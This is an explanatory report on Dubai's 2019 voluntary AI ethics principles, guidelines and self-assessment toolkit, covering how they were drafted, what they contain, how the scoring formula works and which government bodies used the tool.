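# Smart Dubai's 2019 AI Principles, Ethics Guidelines and Ethical AI Toolkit

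## How Smart Dubai came to write AI guidelines, 2017 to March 2019

The Ethical AI Toolkit is voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) that Smart Dubai, the digital government office of the emirate of Dubai, launched on 8 January 2019. It has three parts. The AI Principles are twelve short statements grouped under Ethics, Security, Humanity and Inclusiveness. The AI Ethics Guidelines give detailed advice on the Ethics principles. The third part is an online self-assessment questionnaire that organisations can use to score their own AI systems. According to Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, the intended users are government bodies that buy or build AI, companies that supply it to government or to customers, and any interested individual. The office hoped that others would eventually adopt common policies, "not just in Dubai but around the world".

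### Smart Dubai's mandate

Dubai is one of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It has its own ruler and government, and a federal government acts for the whole country. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is both Ruler of Dubai and the UAE's vice-president and prime minister, but the two governments issue separate laws and run separate offices. Smart Dubai belonged to the emirate's government. It advised the federal government but had no authority over the other six emirates.

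In December 2015, the Ruler created the office by law. According to TradeArabia's *Dubai ruler issues new laws for Smart City* (2015), its job was to develop policy and strategic plans for information technology and "smart government", supervise the departments' move to digital services, and approve joint projects. It could enter partnerships with organisations inside and outside Dubai, and could propose changes to legislation but not make them.

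A 2020 law turned the Smart Dubai Office into the Smart Dubai Department, as Gulf News reported in *Smart Dubai Office is now Smart Dubai Department*. In 2021 the Ruler set up the Dubai Digital Authority, usually known as Digital Dubai. It took in the Smart Dubai Department, its technical arm and the emirate's data, statistics and electronic security bodies, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law establishing Dubai Digital Authority*.

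Someone who breaks a law can face a penalty or a claim in court. Guidance sets out what the issuer recommends, and ignoring it carries no penalty in itself, although an agency can make it binding on its own staff or suppliers by writing it into internal rules or contracts. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide for lawyers, reports that a federal decree-law of 2021 governs personal data in the UAE but that no law deals specifically with AI. It cites Smart Dubai's principles and guidelines as an example of the policy statements used instead.

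### The AI Lab and the federal strategy

Smart Dubai ran AI services for more than two years before publishing anything on their ethics. In October 2016 its technical arm launched Saad, a chatbot that answered questions about setting up a business. In February 2017 Smart Dubai and IBM presented a government-wide AI roadmap and announced plans for an AI Lab, according to a Veolia Institute (2018) interview with Wesam Lootah, the head of the technical arm.

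The lab opened its programme with a workshop on 27 March 2017. Khaleej Times' *Dubai's Smart Lab accelerates AI move* (2017) reported that the lab would train more than 200 government employees and some people from the private sector, provide tools for experiments and prototypes, and help turn ideas into working services. "We have no choice but to embrace technology," said Aisha bin Bishr, Smart Dubai's director general, and Lootah praised machines for being consistent and avoiding mistakes. The newspaper's report did not mention ethics. By November, seven Dubai government institutions were taking part in a second workshop with IBM, two more than in the first, according to Al Bawaba's *Smart Dubai Organises Training Workshop to Help Implement Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2017).

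Younus Al Nasser, an assistant director general of Smart Dubai who also ran its data arm, later described the lab as a production line of AI uses for the city. In an interview for Express Computer's *Dubai's unique approach to AI*, he listed policing, land development, education and environmental services among the lab's fields. A faulty system could seriously harm a resident in several of these fields, so the office that was spreading AI through the government had a practical reason to say how departments should use it.

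The federal government was also working on AI. In 2017 it appointed Omar Al Olama, then 27, as the world's first minister of state for AI, and that October, by Al Nasser's account, it launched the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence. (Song's *Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, a case study for a United Nations smart-cities initiative, dates the strategy to 2018, possibly because Song, who worked for the Dubai Digital Authority, cites the longer *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*.) One of the strategy's five themes was to issue a government law on the safe use of AI. Dubai's voluntary guidelines therefore appeared while a federal law was planned, at least on paper, but the lawyers' guide of 2024 still found none specific to AI. Smart Dubai led the data committee of the UAE's AI council and, Al Nasser said, was also advising the council on nationwide ethics guidelines.

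### Drafting, consultation and launch

Bin Bishr spoke about the drafting in 2018, at a Google conference on AI in Amsterdam. In *How Dubai is striving to ensure artificial intelligence is 'ethical'*, an article for the UAE newspaper The National, Corkery quoted her as saying that Smart Dubai had "a specific team developing what we call AI principles and ethics". Bin Bishr said the first draft was "much aligned" with the seven principles that Google had set out that year, after its employees protested against its work with the US military on drone strikes. She gave Corkery no details of the draft.

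Simmons & Simmons' *AI and Ethics in the UAE* (2019), a law firm commentary, repeated the remark and read too much into it, discussing "the role of Google's principles in shaping Smart Dubai's principles". Bin Bishr had said that a draft resembled Google's text, and she said so at Google's own event. That is some evidence of influence, but two such documents could easily resemble each other without it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles and guidelines from around the world, including Smart Dubai's, and found five themes that each appeared in more than half: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Anyone drafting principles in 2018 was likely to share several of these themes with Google.

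Sources differ on which part of Smart Dubai wrote the guidelines. Song credits the AI Lab, while a UAE Government publication credits the Dubai Data Establishment, the data arm that Al Nasser ran. Both units were part of Smart Dubai and may well have shared the work.

In its launch announcement Smart Dubai (2019) described the method as a benchmarking exercise, which presumably means a comparison with frameworks that other bodies had already published, together with a consultation. It did not say which frameworks it had compared. It did name many of the bodies that gave early feedback:

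- **Government:** the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority, the Dubai Electronic Security Centre, the Dubai Health Authority, the Roads and Transport Authority, Dubai Municipality, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority and the Dubai Land Department.
- **Companies:** Microsoft, IBM, Google, the telecoms operator Etisalat and the accounting and consulting firm PwC.

It made sense to consult the agencies, since they run hospitals, roads, power and property records and would have to work with the advice. The companies came with their own positions, and Jobin and colleagues' collection includes AI principles or frameworks published by Microsoft, IBM, Google and PwC's British firm. Smart Dubai did not report what any of the twelve had asked for, or what it changed in response, so outsiders cannot tell whether the consultation altered the text.

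The launch of the guidelines is best dated to January 2019. Smart Dubai announced them on 8 January, and a day later Flood (2019), in *Dubai issues formal guidance on what AI ethics should look like*, wrote that the government had "just published" them. In March 2019, Cities Today's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also put the launch in January. Jobin and colleagues found no date and entered "2018?" in their list. One secondary account dates the guidelines document to 1 February 2019 and attributes that date to Digital Dubai. The February date might belong to a revised file or a later upload, but that is a guess.

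### The case for voluntary guidance

In the launch announcement, Bin Bishr accepted that AI needed regulation but said the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules to govern it". In the meantime, she said, organisations wanted advice and regulators had to learn how to oversee the technology, but neither was a reason for restrictions that might stifle innovation. Smart Dubai added that each company was dealing with ethical issues in its own way, and that firms unsure of what the government would do next might hold back on research. It also expected people to trust AI more once they could see companies following advice that anyone could read online.

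The claim about immaturity is reasonable for AI as a whole but less so for particular uses. As Simmons & Simmons pointed out two months after the launch, the European Union's data protection regulation already restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Dubai could likewise have written a fixed rule for one narrow practice, such as automated refusals of a public service, and left the rest to guidance.

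The evidence supported Smart Dubai's point about fragmentation. Private companies had issued 19 of the 84 documents in the collection by Jobin and colleagues, more than any other type of issuer, and the meaning and application of the same words varied between documents. A common text would help if companies adopted it, but a voluntary scheme does not require them to, and until they do, the text only adds to the number of documents.

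The argument from uncertainty is harder to accept, because a company that postpones a project for fear of a future law learns little from guidance that commits the government to nothing. Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, acknowledged in an early 2019 article for Apolitical, a website for public servants, that there was "no clear path to hard(er) regulation". He mentioned critics who considered ethical principles too broad to mean anything and would rather train officials to use good judgement alongside AI, and replied, "We do not necessarily disagree." He also wondered whether Smart Dubai would still be paying attention to its toolkit in three years.

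Collinge made a different and better case for the toolkit. Much of AI's effect would fall on city services, and a city office is closer to those projects than a national or international body. The AI Lab would try systems out, the self-assessment tool would provide evidence of where developers struggled, and Smart Dubai would revise its advice accordingly. On this view, voluntary guidance is a way to find out which rules would be worth having. That works only if enough organisations use the tool and Smart Dubai acts on what they report.

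Smart Dubai may also have chosen guidance because that was something it could publish itself, whereas a law had to come from the Ruler. Guidance was therefore the quickest thing for the office to produce, though none of its officials gave this as a motive.

### The AI Ethics Advisory Board

At the launch, Smart Dubai promised a board of outside and government experts to review the guidelines and keep improving them. The board first met in March 2019, with two more meetings planned that year. Smart Dubai (2019) gave the day as "Thursday, March 19", but 19 March 2019 was a Tuesday, so either the weekday or the date is wrong. Members discussed the board's vision, mission and objectives and agreed on a roadmap. Smart Dubai listed twelve members, including the chair.

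| Member | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| Younus Al Nasser (chair) | Assistant Director General, Smart Dubai; CEO, Smart Dubai Data |
| Hessa Al Balooshi | Director of Smart Services, Smart Dubai |
| Okan Geray | Strategic Planning Advisor, Smart Dubai |
| Fadi Salem | Director of Policy Research, Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government |
| Marwan Bin Haidar | Head of innovation (executive vice president), Dubai Electricity and Water Authority |
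| Khaled AlRazooqi | General Director of the AI Department, Dubai Police |
| Marwan AlZarouni | Director of Information Services, Dubai Electronic Security Centre |
| Cyrus Hodes | Expert group member, Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |
| Bashar Kilani | Region Executive, IBM Middle East |
| Hazar Alzaki | Head of Government Affairs, Microsoft Gulf |
| Selim Edde | Head of Public Policy and Government Relations, Google |
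| Erica Crosland | Senior Associate, Eversheds Sutherland (a law firm) |

Smart Dubai gave the board an advisory role, asking it to explore how AI ethics would work in practice, look for policy instruments that could adapt as the technology changed, and give strategic advice on the path from "soft regulation" to trustworthy innovation. Al Nasser told Express Computer that the board would oversee the future of the guidelines and the toolkit and consider what "enabling regulation" might look like. Smart Dubai mentioned no power to inspect a system, hear a complaint or require an agency to change anything. Song describes compliance with the principles as decentralised by design, which in practice left it to each organisation.

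The advisory board's members were well placed to catch impractical or outdated advice. Dubai Police and the electricity and water authority could say which recommendations would work in a running service. IBM, Microsoft and Google knew how far their products' outputs could be explained, Crosland could speak to the law, and Hodes was familiar with what other countries were drafting.

The board was much less well placed to object to an AI project as such. Three of its twelve members worked for Smart Dubai, and one of those three chaired the board, which was to review Smart Dubai's own text. Five of the organisations with seats had already commented on the draft. IBM had also helped to set up the AI Lab, and Microsoft and Google sent their government relations staff. That same month, Simmons & Simmons pointed out that companies answer first to their shareholders and governments to their citizens,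 and that these duties can conflict. Jobin and colleagues reported a suspicion that companies favour non-binding policy of this kind because it helps them avoid regulation. Nothing suggests that any member of Dubai's board acted this way, but the companies with seats had a commercial interest in whether binding rules would replace the guidance.

The board, which Collinge called "deliberately diverse", was diverse by profession. But Smart Dubai listed no advocacy group and no one representing patients, consumers, migrant workers or other groups an AI system might make decisions about. Such members could have reported harms that operators and suppliers would not see, and could have asked whether an agency should build a given system at all. The gap matters most for policing, because the head of the police force's AI department sat on the board but no listed member represented the people the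 force might use AI to watch or question.

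## What the 2019 principles and guidelines ask for

The text that the advisory board was to review opens with the twelve AI Principles. Song's list, paraphrased below, groups them under four headings.

| Head | Principles |
|---|---|
| Ethics | AI systems should be fair. They should be accountable. They should be transparent. They should be as explainable as the technology allows. |
| Security | AI systems will be safe, secure and under human control. They should be unable to hurt, destroy or deceive people on their own. |
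| Humanity | AI systems should have human values and benefit society. There should be a plan for a future with more and more intelligent AI. |
| Inclusiveness | The whole world should take part in governing AI. All of society should share its benefits. AI systems should promote human values, freedom and dignity. They should respect privacy. |

Smart Dubai wrote detailed guidelines only for the Ethics heading. The other eight principles are single statements, although organisations would need just as much help applying some of them. A hospital could learn from the guidelines how to check the data behind a diagnostic system, but not how long to keep patients' records or which staff should be able to switch the system off. The principle on increasingly intelligent AI does not specify who should draw up the plan. No single company or agency could carry out the principle on global governance.

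The UAE's national AI Office later reused much of the Dubai text. Song reports that the Office worked with Dubai's AI Lab and referred to the Dubai guidelines when it wrote the federal guidelines, the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022). The federal definition of bias almost certainly came from Smart Dubai, because it cites a dictionary page that the drafters viewed on 4 October 2018, three months before the Dubai launch. The advice to adopt a "Trustworthy AI assessment list" is probably a later addition, because it repeats guidelines that a European Union (EU) expert group completed in April 2019. Most of the federal definitions and examples have no such clues to their age, so while they show how the UAE came to understand these ideas, they do not prove that Smart Dubai used the same words in 2019.

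### Organisations, decisions and strengths of advice

Smart Dubai addressed the guidelines to AI developer organisations and AI operator organisations. In the federal guidelines' example, a company that builds a facial recognition system and sells it to a border force is a developer, and the border force is an operator. An organisation can be both. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, then interviews only those near the top. The supplier is the developer and the employer is the operator. If the employer also tunes the software on its own personnel records, it is a developer too under the federal definitions. The applicants are AI subjects because the ranking directly affects them.

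The UAE Government counts a chatbot as AI if it changes how it treats customers based on past cases, but not if it gives prewritten answers according to fixed rules. By the same test, a program that rejects every applicant without a degree is not AI. Guidance on AI would therefore not apply to it, even though its rule could be as unfair as any that a learning system produces.

An organisation that uses Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* first classes its system by the decisions involved, which may be non-significant, significant or critical. The class determines which guidelines apply. The federal definitions and examples help to tell the classes apart:

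- A little-known website's choice of an article to show a visitor is non-significant, since it hardly affects anyone. On a popular website the same choices can together become significant, because a bias would reach a great many users.
- A company's decision to make an employee redundant is significant, since it can upset that person's finances.
- A court's verdict in a case that carries a life sentence is critical, because of what it does to the defendant and because it sets a precedent.

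Ranking job applicants is significant under these definitions because it affects a person's chance of a job and an income. It is probably not critical, although an employer might reasonably classify the selection of judges or surgeons as critical. Organisations classify their own systems, and Smart Dubai did not plan to check the classifications. A cautious employer and a careless one could therefore classify identical software differently and have different duties.

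Smart Dubai uses "should" for measures it highly recommends and "should consider" for those it moderately recommends. Neither kind is compulsory, but the first counts for more in the tool's score. If "should consider" is read literally, an employer can follow it by thinking about a measure and then deciding against it. The federal guidelines also use a weaker phrase, "could consider", for formal assessments of whether a system discriminates.

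### Fairness

The UAE National Program for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Guide* summarises the steps in Smart Dubai's fairness guidelines. The guidelines ask organisations to consider how diversity affects the way they develop and deploy a system, and whether their data represent the people it will affect. Organisations should also test for bias in the decision process before release, check that different groups of users can use the system fairly, and keep evaluating the fairness of significant decisions afterwards.

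The UAE Government's example of unrepresentative data is an employer much like the one above, whose screening software learns from records of current staff. Most of the staff share an ethnic background, and the software begins to sort applicants by name and nationality. The government suggests testing to discover this, then balancing the training data or using only the relevant fields. Removing fields may not be enough, because software can often guess nationality from a school or a first language. The *AI Guide* describes a real case in which Amazon gave up an internal project to vet job applications after the software, which had learned from the records of a male-dominated industry, kept marking down women. An employer would therefore have to compare the results for different groups as well as inspect the inputs.

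Better data are not always available. In another federal example, a relief agency uses social media posts to find the communities worst hit by a disaster. Places with few smartphones produce few posts and could be overlooked, so the agency also uses traditional methods to find people in need. An employer could similarly have recruiters read applications from people whose backgrounds hardly appear in the training data.

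The guidelines object only to "non-operational bias", which the UAE Government defines as any bias that is not a design feature or is not important to the system's stated purpose. An acceptable bias must therefore be both deliberate and important to that purpose. Under this definition, hiring software may favour Arabic speakers for a job as an Arabic translator, but it may not favour applicants whose names resemble those of current staff. The weakness of the definition is that the organisation states the purpose itself. An employer that wants "people who fit our existing team" could present a preference for one nationality as part of the design.

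Under the federal guidelines, significant decisions should also be "provably fair", but what an employer must prove depends on its definition of fairness. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Software that shortlists exactly the qualified people treats equally qualified men and women alike, but picks men more often. If it shortlists 40 of each, the rates match, but ten qualified men lose their places to ten unqualified women. The guidelines lean towards the first approach when they ask whether people in the same circumstances receive equal treatment. They then tell each organisation to choose a definition, write it down and give reasons. This is sensible because the right definition varies from case to case, but two employers could both report that their software is fair and mean different things.

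### Accountability

An AI system is never responsible for what it does, so an employer cannot answer a complaint by blaming the software. In the UAE Government's version of the principle, the people who design, develop and deploy a system share the responsibility. The principle does not set each party's share, so the supplier and the employer would have to settle that in their contract. Both should consider naming someone to investigate any loss or damage and put it right.

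Operators should also work out how a wrong decision would harm the person it affects. The federal guidelines describe a foreign service that looked for parents who owed child maintenance and often identified the wrong people because of misspelled names and missing data. Some received large bills or lost access to their wages, and objecting was slow and complicated. Hiring mistakes are harder to notice than a false bill, because a good applicant whom the software ranks low may never find out. The employer would have to look for its own errors, for instance by asking recruiters to read a random sample of rejected applications.

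Under another federal guideline, operators are to use only AI systems supported by academic or industrial research. If employers took this seriously, it could greatly affect hiring. For example, a supplier that offered to judge applicants' honesty from their facial movements would have to produce research showing that this works.

GCC LexAI's *Smart Dubai AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines*, an AI-generated summary of the Dubai document, lists a right to challenge significant automated decisions and, where appropriate, to opt out of them. The UAE Government gives both stronger and weaker advice on challenges. Operators should provide a convenient procedure for challenging significant decisions and tell people about it. They should consider providing one for non-significant decisions too, and having human reviewers who can overturn a result. An employer could therefore follow all the stronger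 advice and still have the software that rejected an applicant handle the appeal, which would be of little use to the applicant.

For significant decisions, the federal guidelines call for quality checks at least as strict as those on a person doing the same job. For critical decisions, they also call for an external audit. An employer that classed its hiring software's decisions as significant could therefore do all the checking itself. However, the short federal statement of the accountability principle recommends external audits for AI systems in general. The two passages are not quite consistent, and an employer that wanted to avoid the expense of an audit would probably follow the narrower one.

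### Transparency and explainability

The transparency guidelines cover keeping records of how a system reached a decision and telling people about the AI. According to GCC LexAI's summary, organisations should consider making significant decisions traceable, especially where a decision could cause loss, harm or damage. The employer would need to keep the application as the software received it, the score, the software version and any change a recruiter made afterwards. Otherwise nobody reviewing an appeal months later could work out what had happened, particularly if the supplier had since updated the product.

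Operators should also tell people to what extent they are dealing with AI. The employer could say in its job advertisement that software ranks the applications, and whether a person reads those near the bottom. This takes little effort, and applicants need the information to use their right to challenge a decision, since those who think a recruiter turned them down have no reason to question the software.

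A notice of this kind does not tell people why they failed. Under the explainability guidelines, operators should also consider giving people a general account of how the system works and a way to ask for the reasons behind a particular significant decision. A useful answer to a rejected applicant might be that the job required five years' experience and the application showed two. The applicant could then correct a mistake, challenge the requirement or apply for something else.

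Smart Dubai limited this principle to what is technically possible. The limit is realistic, because nobody can fully explain the output of a large neural network, a system that learns by adjusting millions of numbers or more. But how much an organisation can explain depends on which system it buys. A points system with ten published criteria is much easier to explain than a neural network that reads whole CVs. If "possible" means possible for the chosen system, an employer can lighten its duty by choosing an opaque product. It would be better to read the principle as covering the choice of system too, so that an employer needs a good reason to prefer one it cannot explain.

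### Comparison with other frameworks

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles, including Smart Dubai's, and sorted their contents into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and promotion of human values. Dubai's twelve principles touch on all eight, but the match is loosest for professional responsibility. That theme includes thinking about long-term effects, and the closest Dubai principle is the one on increasingly intelligent AI. The detailed guidelines are narrower, concentrating on accountability, transparency and explainability, and fairness. They address human control mainly through appeals and opting out.

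The EU expert group covered more subjects in detail than Smart Dubai did. The European Commission published a draft of the group's guidelines for consultation in December 2018, as Apolitical's *AI ethics and Dubai* mentions, so Smart Dubai's text came out between that draft and the final version of April 2019. The final version has seven requirements, and its checklist covers human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and the environment as well as the subjects of Dubai's guidelines. *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (2020) counts 129 items in the pilot version of the checklist. An employer that used the EU list would have had to consider how it handled applicants' personal data and whether its recruiters could overrule the software. The EU group wrote several pages on privacy and human control in 2019, which suggests that Smart Dubai could have done so too.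 The group later produced a self-assessment tool called ALTAI, which *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes as a structured and practical way to evaluate AI systems. The EU's binding AI Act of 2024 refers to the guidelines in its preamble.

Singapore's data protection regulator published its Model AI Governance Framework later in January 2019. It concentrates on how a company should organise itself: who is responsible for AI, how involved people should be in a decision, how to manage data and models, and how to communicate with customers. A company decides how much human involvement it needs by considering both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Smart Dubai classifies decisions by their stakes alone, so hiring software that is usually right falls into the same class as hiring software that is often wrong. Singapore's approach is better on this point,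 although a company needs some evidence of error rates to use it. The regulator published a second edition and a self-assessment guide in 2020, both of which *RCModel* cites. Singapore has since added frameworks for generative AI and for AI agents.

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) lists the Dubai, EU and Singapore texts as frameworks. It puts tools in a separate category, which includes IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn, Google's What-If Tool and PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit. All four companies had commented on Smart Dubai's draft. A developer can use software such as Fairlearn to measure whether a hiring model selects men and women at different rates. An employer that wanted to follow the fairness guidelines would need a measurement like this and would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

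### Whether Dubai was the first city

In its launch announcement, Smart Dubai called its questionnaire the world's first AI ethics self-assessment tool endorsed by a city government. A broader claim in Express Computer was that Dubai was the first city to set a voluntary approach that would help businesses and governments create fair and accountable AI.

An earlier toolkit that San Francisco helped make is good evidence against the broader claim. GovEx, a centre at Johns Hopkins University that works with governments on data, began serious work on an algorithm toolkit in February 2018. According to Route Fifty's *Making Algorithms Less Biased* (2018), its partners included DataSF, San Francisco's data office, and the project grew out of reports that courts were setting bail and sentences with algorithms that relied on racially biased arrest data. The toolkit was a set of questions that officials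 with no data science background could ask about a project. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cities are using data to make decisions more than ever* (2018) dates its release to September 2018, four months before Dubai's launch. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the City and County of San Francisco as one of the toolkit's makers.

Dubai may well have been the first city government to issue a scored self-assessment of AI ethics. A broader claim to be first is harder to defend, because San Francisco had already helped to publish voluntary guidance on much the same problems. San Francisco was one partner in a project led by a university centre, and that toolkit was for government officials and covered algorithms in general. Smart Dubai published its own tool, specifically about AI, which gave each system a percentage score and was offered to private companies as well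 as government bodies.

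## How the self-assessment tool works and who used it, 2019 to 2020

An organisation gets its percentage by filling in an online form about one AI system. Smart Dubai suggested starting the form while the system was still an idea, and intended it to remain useful through development and maintenance. The organisation first describes the system and classifies its decisions. The form then shows the guidelines for that class.

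The next part covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability in turn. For each guideline, the organisation rates its performance as Full, Partial, None or Not applicable, and must explain any Not applicable rating. It also ticks which mitigations, or practical measures that help meet the guideline, it has used, and can add its own. For example, an employer with hiring software might record that it compared how often the software shortlisted men and women. Some mitigations come with further questions.

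The last page gives the score and any alerts. Smart Dubai awards 1 point for Full, 0.7 for Partial and 0 for None or Not applicable, then multiplies the points by the guideline's weight:

score = sum of (weight × points) ÷ highest possible sum × 100%

The weights are higher for "should" than for "should consider", but Smart Dubai's explanation gives no figures for them. The formula also leaves out the mitigations, so an organisation could tick none of them and still award itself Full.

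Smart Dubai calls a score above 70% "decent" and one from 50% to 70% moderate. It advises more mitigation before a project scoring below 50% goes ahead. The tool shows an alert for each applicable "should" guideline on which the organisation has taken no measures.

### A worked example

Suppose ten guidelines apply to the employer's hiring software, six worded as "should" and four as "should consider". Assuming these have weights of 2 and 1 respectively, the highest possible sum is 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16.

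| The employer's answers | Calculation | Score | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full on everything | 16 ÷ 16 | 100% | 0 |
| None on one "should", Full on the rest | 14 ÷ 16 | 87.5% | 1 |
| None on two "should", Full on the rest | 12 ÷ 16 | 75% | 2 |
| None on all four "should consider", Full on the rest | 12 ÷ 16 | 75% | 0 |
| Partial on everything | 11.2 ÷ 16 | 70% | 0 |

Answering Partial for every guideline gives exactly 70% whatever the weights are, because each guideline earns 0.7 of its maximum, and 70% is the top of the moderate band. If the employer then raises a single "should consider" guideline to Full, the score becomes 11.5 ÷ 16, or 71.9%, and the system counts as decent even though nine of its ten guidelines are only partly met. This scoring is lenient, since the same answers would give 53% if Partial earned half of the maximum.

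The percentage can also hide a serious gap. If the two neglected "should" guidelines in the table were those on testing for bias before release and checking for it afterwards, the employer would still get a decent score even though nobody had ever tested the software for bias. The alerts would show this, so they are more useful than the percentage to anyone deciding whether to go ahead.

How an employer classifies its decisions can also affect its score. If those two guidelines applied only to significant decisions, an employer that classified its decisions as non-significant would no longer have to count the two guidelines. Its score would rise from 75% to 12 ÷ 12, or 100%, and both alerts would disappear.

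Smart Dubai doesn't say clearly how an answer of "Not applicable" affects the highest possible sum. The employer might find that one "should" guideline has no bearing on the hiring software, and fully meet the other nine. If the guideline still counts towards the highest possible sum, the employer gets 87.5% and loses marks for an honest answer. If it doesn't count, the employer gets 100%, but any organisation could then improve its score by declaring awkward guidelines irrelevant. The zero points given for "Not applicable" suggest the first method, while Smart Dubai's statement that the score covers "all applicable guidelines" fits the second.

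### Recorded use

In February 2020, Smart Dubai (2020) announced that organisations had used the tool on 18 AI projects. The Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) accounted for 15 of them. It was the first government body to adopt the toolkit and made it mandatory for all its AI systems. The tool helped the RTA find ethical gaps it had missed, and staff reported learning more about transparency and accountability. Smart Dubai did not name the 15 projects, describe the gaps or say what the RTA changed as a result.

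The RTA had far more AI projects than these fifteen. Dubai Media Office's *RTA updates 5-year Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reported in October 2020 that the authority had finished 32 and was working on another 31. Fifteen would be just under a quarter of that total, although the RTA may have scored more between February and October. The authority had also reviewed how far its departments complied with Smart Dubai's AI ethics standards, but the report does not give the result.

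The other three cases came from Smart Dubai's AI Lab, which used the tool on all its projects:

- The Dubai Health Authority had a system to detect when emergency patients were getting worse.
- The Knowledge and Human Development Authority had a service to help people find a school.
- Dubai Customs had a "risk engine" for customs declarations.

The health system probably had the highest stakes of the three, since staff who relied on it might react too late if it missed a decline. Smart Dubai published no score for any of them. It also said that its own chatbot, Rashid, followed the guidelines, according to the *Case study* by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The study includes no score for Rashid either.

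The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) supplied the only published figure. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai’s Ethical AI Toolkit* reported in November 2020 that DEWA had scored 13 systems, with an average of 89.95%. Most dealt with equipment and supply. They forecast demand and solar output, planned the network, inspected solar panels, looked for water leaks, controlled gas turbines and ranked parts of the distribution network by importance. A few had more to do with people, such as the virtual assistant Rammas and a program to detect tampering. If the tampering was with customers' meters, a false alarm could lead DEWA to accuse an innocent person.

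DEWA's average of about 90% could have come from quite different answers. DEWA could have fully met guidelines carrying two thirds of the weight and partly met the rest, or fully met nine tenths and ignored one tenth. It did not publish the individual scores and alerts that would show how it answered. Many guidelines on explaining decisions to people can have little to do with a gas turbine, so an average this high would have been hard to reach if each answer of "Not applicable" had lost DEWA marks. Perhaps the tool left guidelines marked "Not applicable" out of the calculation, or DEWA classified most of the systems as non-significant.

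DEWA (2020) issued its own version of the announcement, which lists the same 13 systems but leaves out the average. Both versions say DEWA had set a minimum score for a project to count as successful, but neither gives it. DEWA would look more closely at any project that fell short. It had also based several internal policies and quality procedures on the toolkit, and planned to apply the toolkit to current, recent and future projects.

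Smart Dubai's *Ethical AI Toolkit request for information*, a 2020 notice to potential suppliers, also listed Dubai Police, along with the RTA and DEWA, as having "formally acknowledged" adopting the tool. But neither the notice nor Smart Dubai's list of February cases mentioned a police system. Smart Dubai issued the notice mainly to find new products that would help developers deal with the "red flags" the assessment raised. It gave the example of a developer who needed to explain a system better to consumers. The office had evidently realised that the tool could identify such a problem without giving the developer the means to solve it.

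All 31 cases in these announcements belonged to public bodies. Smart Dubai had offered the tool to companies from the start and invited them again when DEWA's results came out, but it named no company that had used it. Some companies may have used it without telling anyone. Smart Dubai counted 17,178 visits to its AI ethics pages in the first year, but these are weak evidence of use because visitors could read the guidelines without using the tool, or return several times. ITU's *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, which also covers a policy from 2022, repeats the February 2020 figures without adding newer ones.

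Low use by companies would not be unusual. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that industry rarely, if ever, used tools of this kind. Academics often write them without asking practitioners what they need, and checklists tend to be long, tedious and hard for anyone but a compliance expert to interpret. Smart Dubai, however, held several usability sessions with people from Dubai's AI sector and said it would use their feedback to improve the tool.

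### What a self-awarded score is worth

Smart Dubai stated that nobody would audit, check or regulate the assessments "during this time", and that a score of 100% "does NOT mean a system is fully ethical". It means only that the organisation believes it has met every guideline that applies. Since the detailed guidelines do not cover security, hiring software that left applicants' personal data vulnerable to theft could still score 100%.

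An audit would test such a belief. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* distinguishes audits of the reasons behind a system's decisions, of its code and of its effects, and treats the auditor's independence as essential. It accepts that an organisation can in theory audit itself for internal purposes. On that view, there is little wrong with the RTA using the form to look for its own mistakes. Problems arise when an agency publicises its score. The paper uses the term "ethics bluewashing" for unsubstantiated claims that make an organisation's systems look more ethical than they are. Nobody outside DEWA could check its score of 89.95%, though DEWA may well have deserved it.

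There was no outside check at the national level. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025) found that the UAE's national AI strategy often mentions ethics but does not provide for mandatory audits, external oversight boards or fines. Digital Dubai later proposed trials of outside assurance, which it described as "going further than our existing toolkit".

The tool's effect also depends on what staff can do with the result. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that most treated ethics as a technical job for individual practitioners. The toolkits called for wider participation but rarely explained how to achieve it, or how to deal with power inside an organisation. Smart Dubai's instructions likewise do not tell a team to consult the people its system will affect, or explain what an engineer should do if a manager wants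 to launch despite three alerts.

The agencies' own rules partly made up for this. At the RTA, a manager could not skip the assessment as a waste of time, at least if the authority enforced its rule. At DEWA, a low score gave an engineer official grounds to ask for a closer look. But a pass mark also gives a team a reason to mark itself generously, and a few changes from Partial to Full are enough to raise a score. DEWA could have reduced this temptation by having someone from another department check a sample of the forms, but neither version of its announcement mentions such a check.

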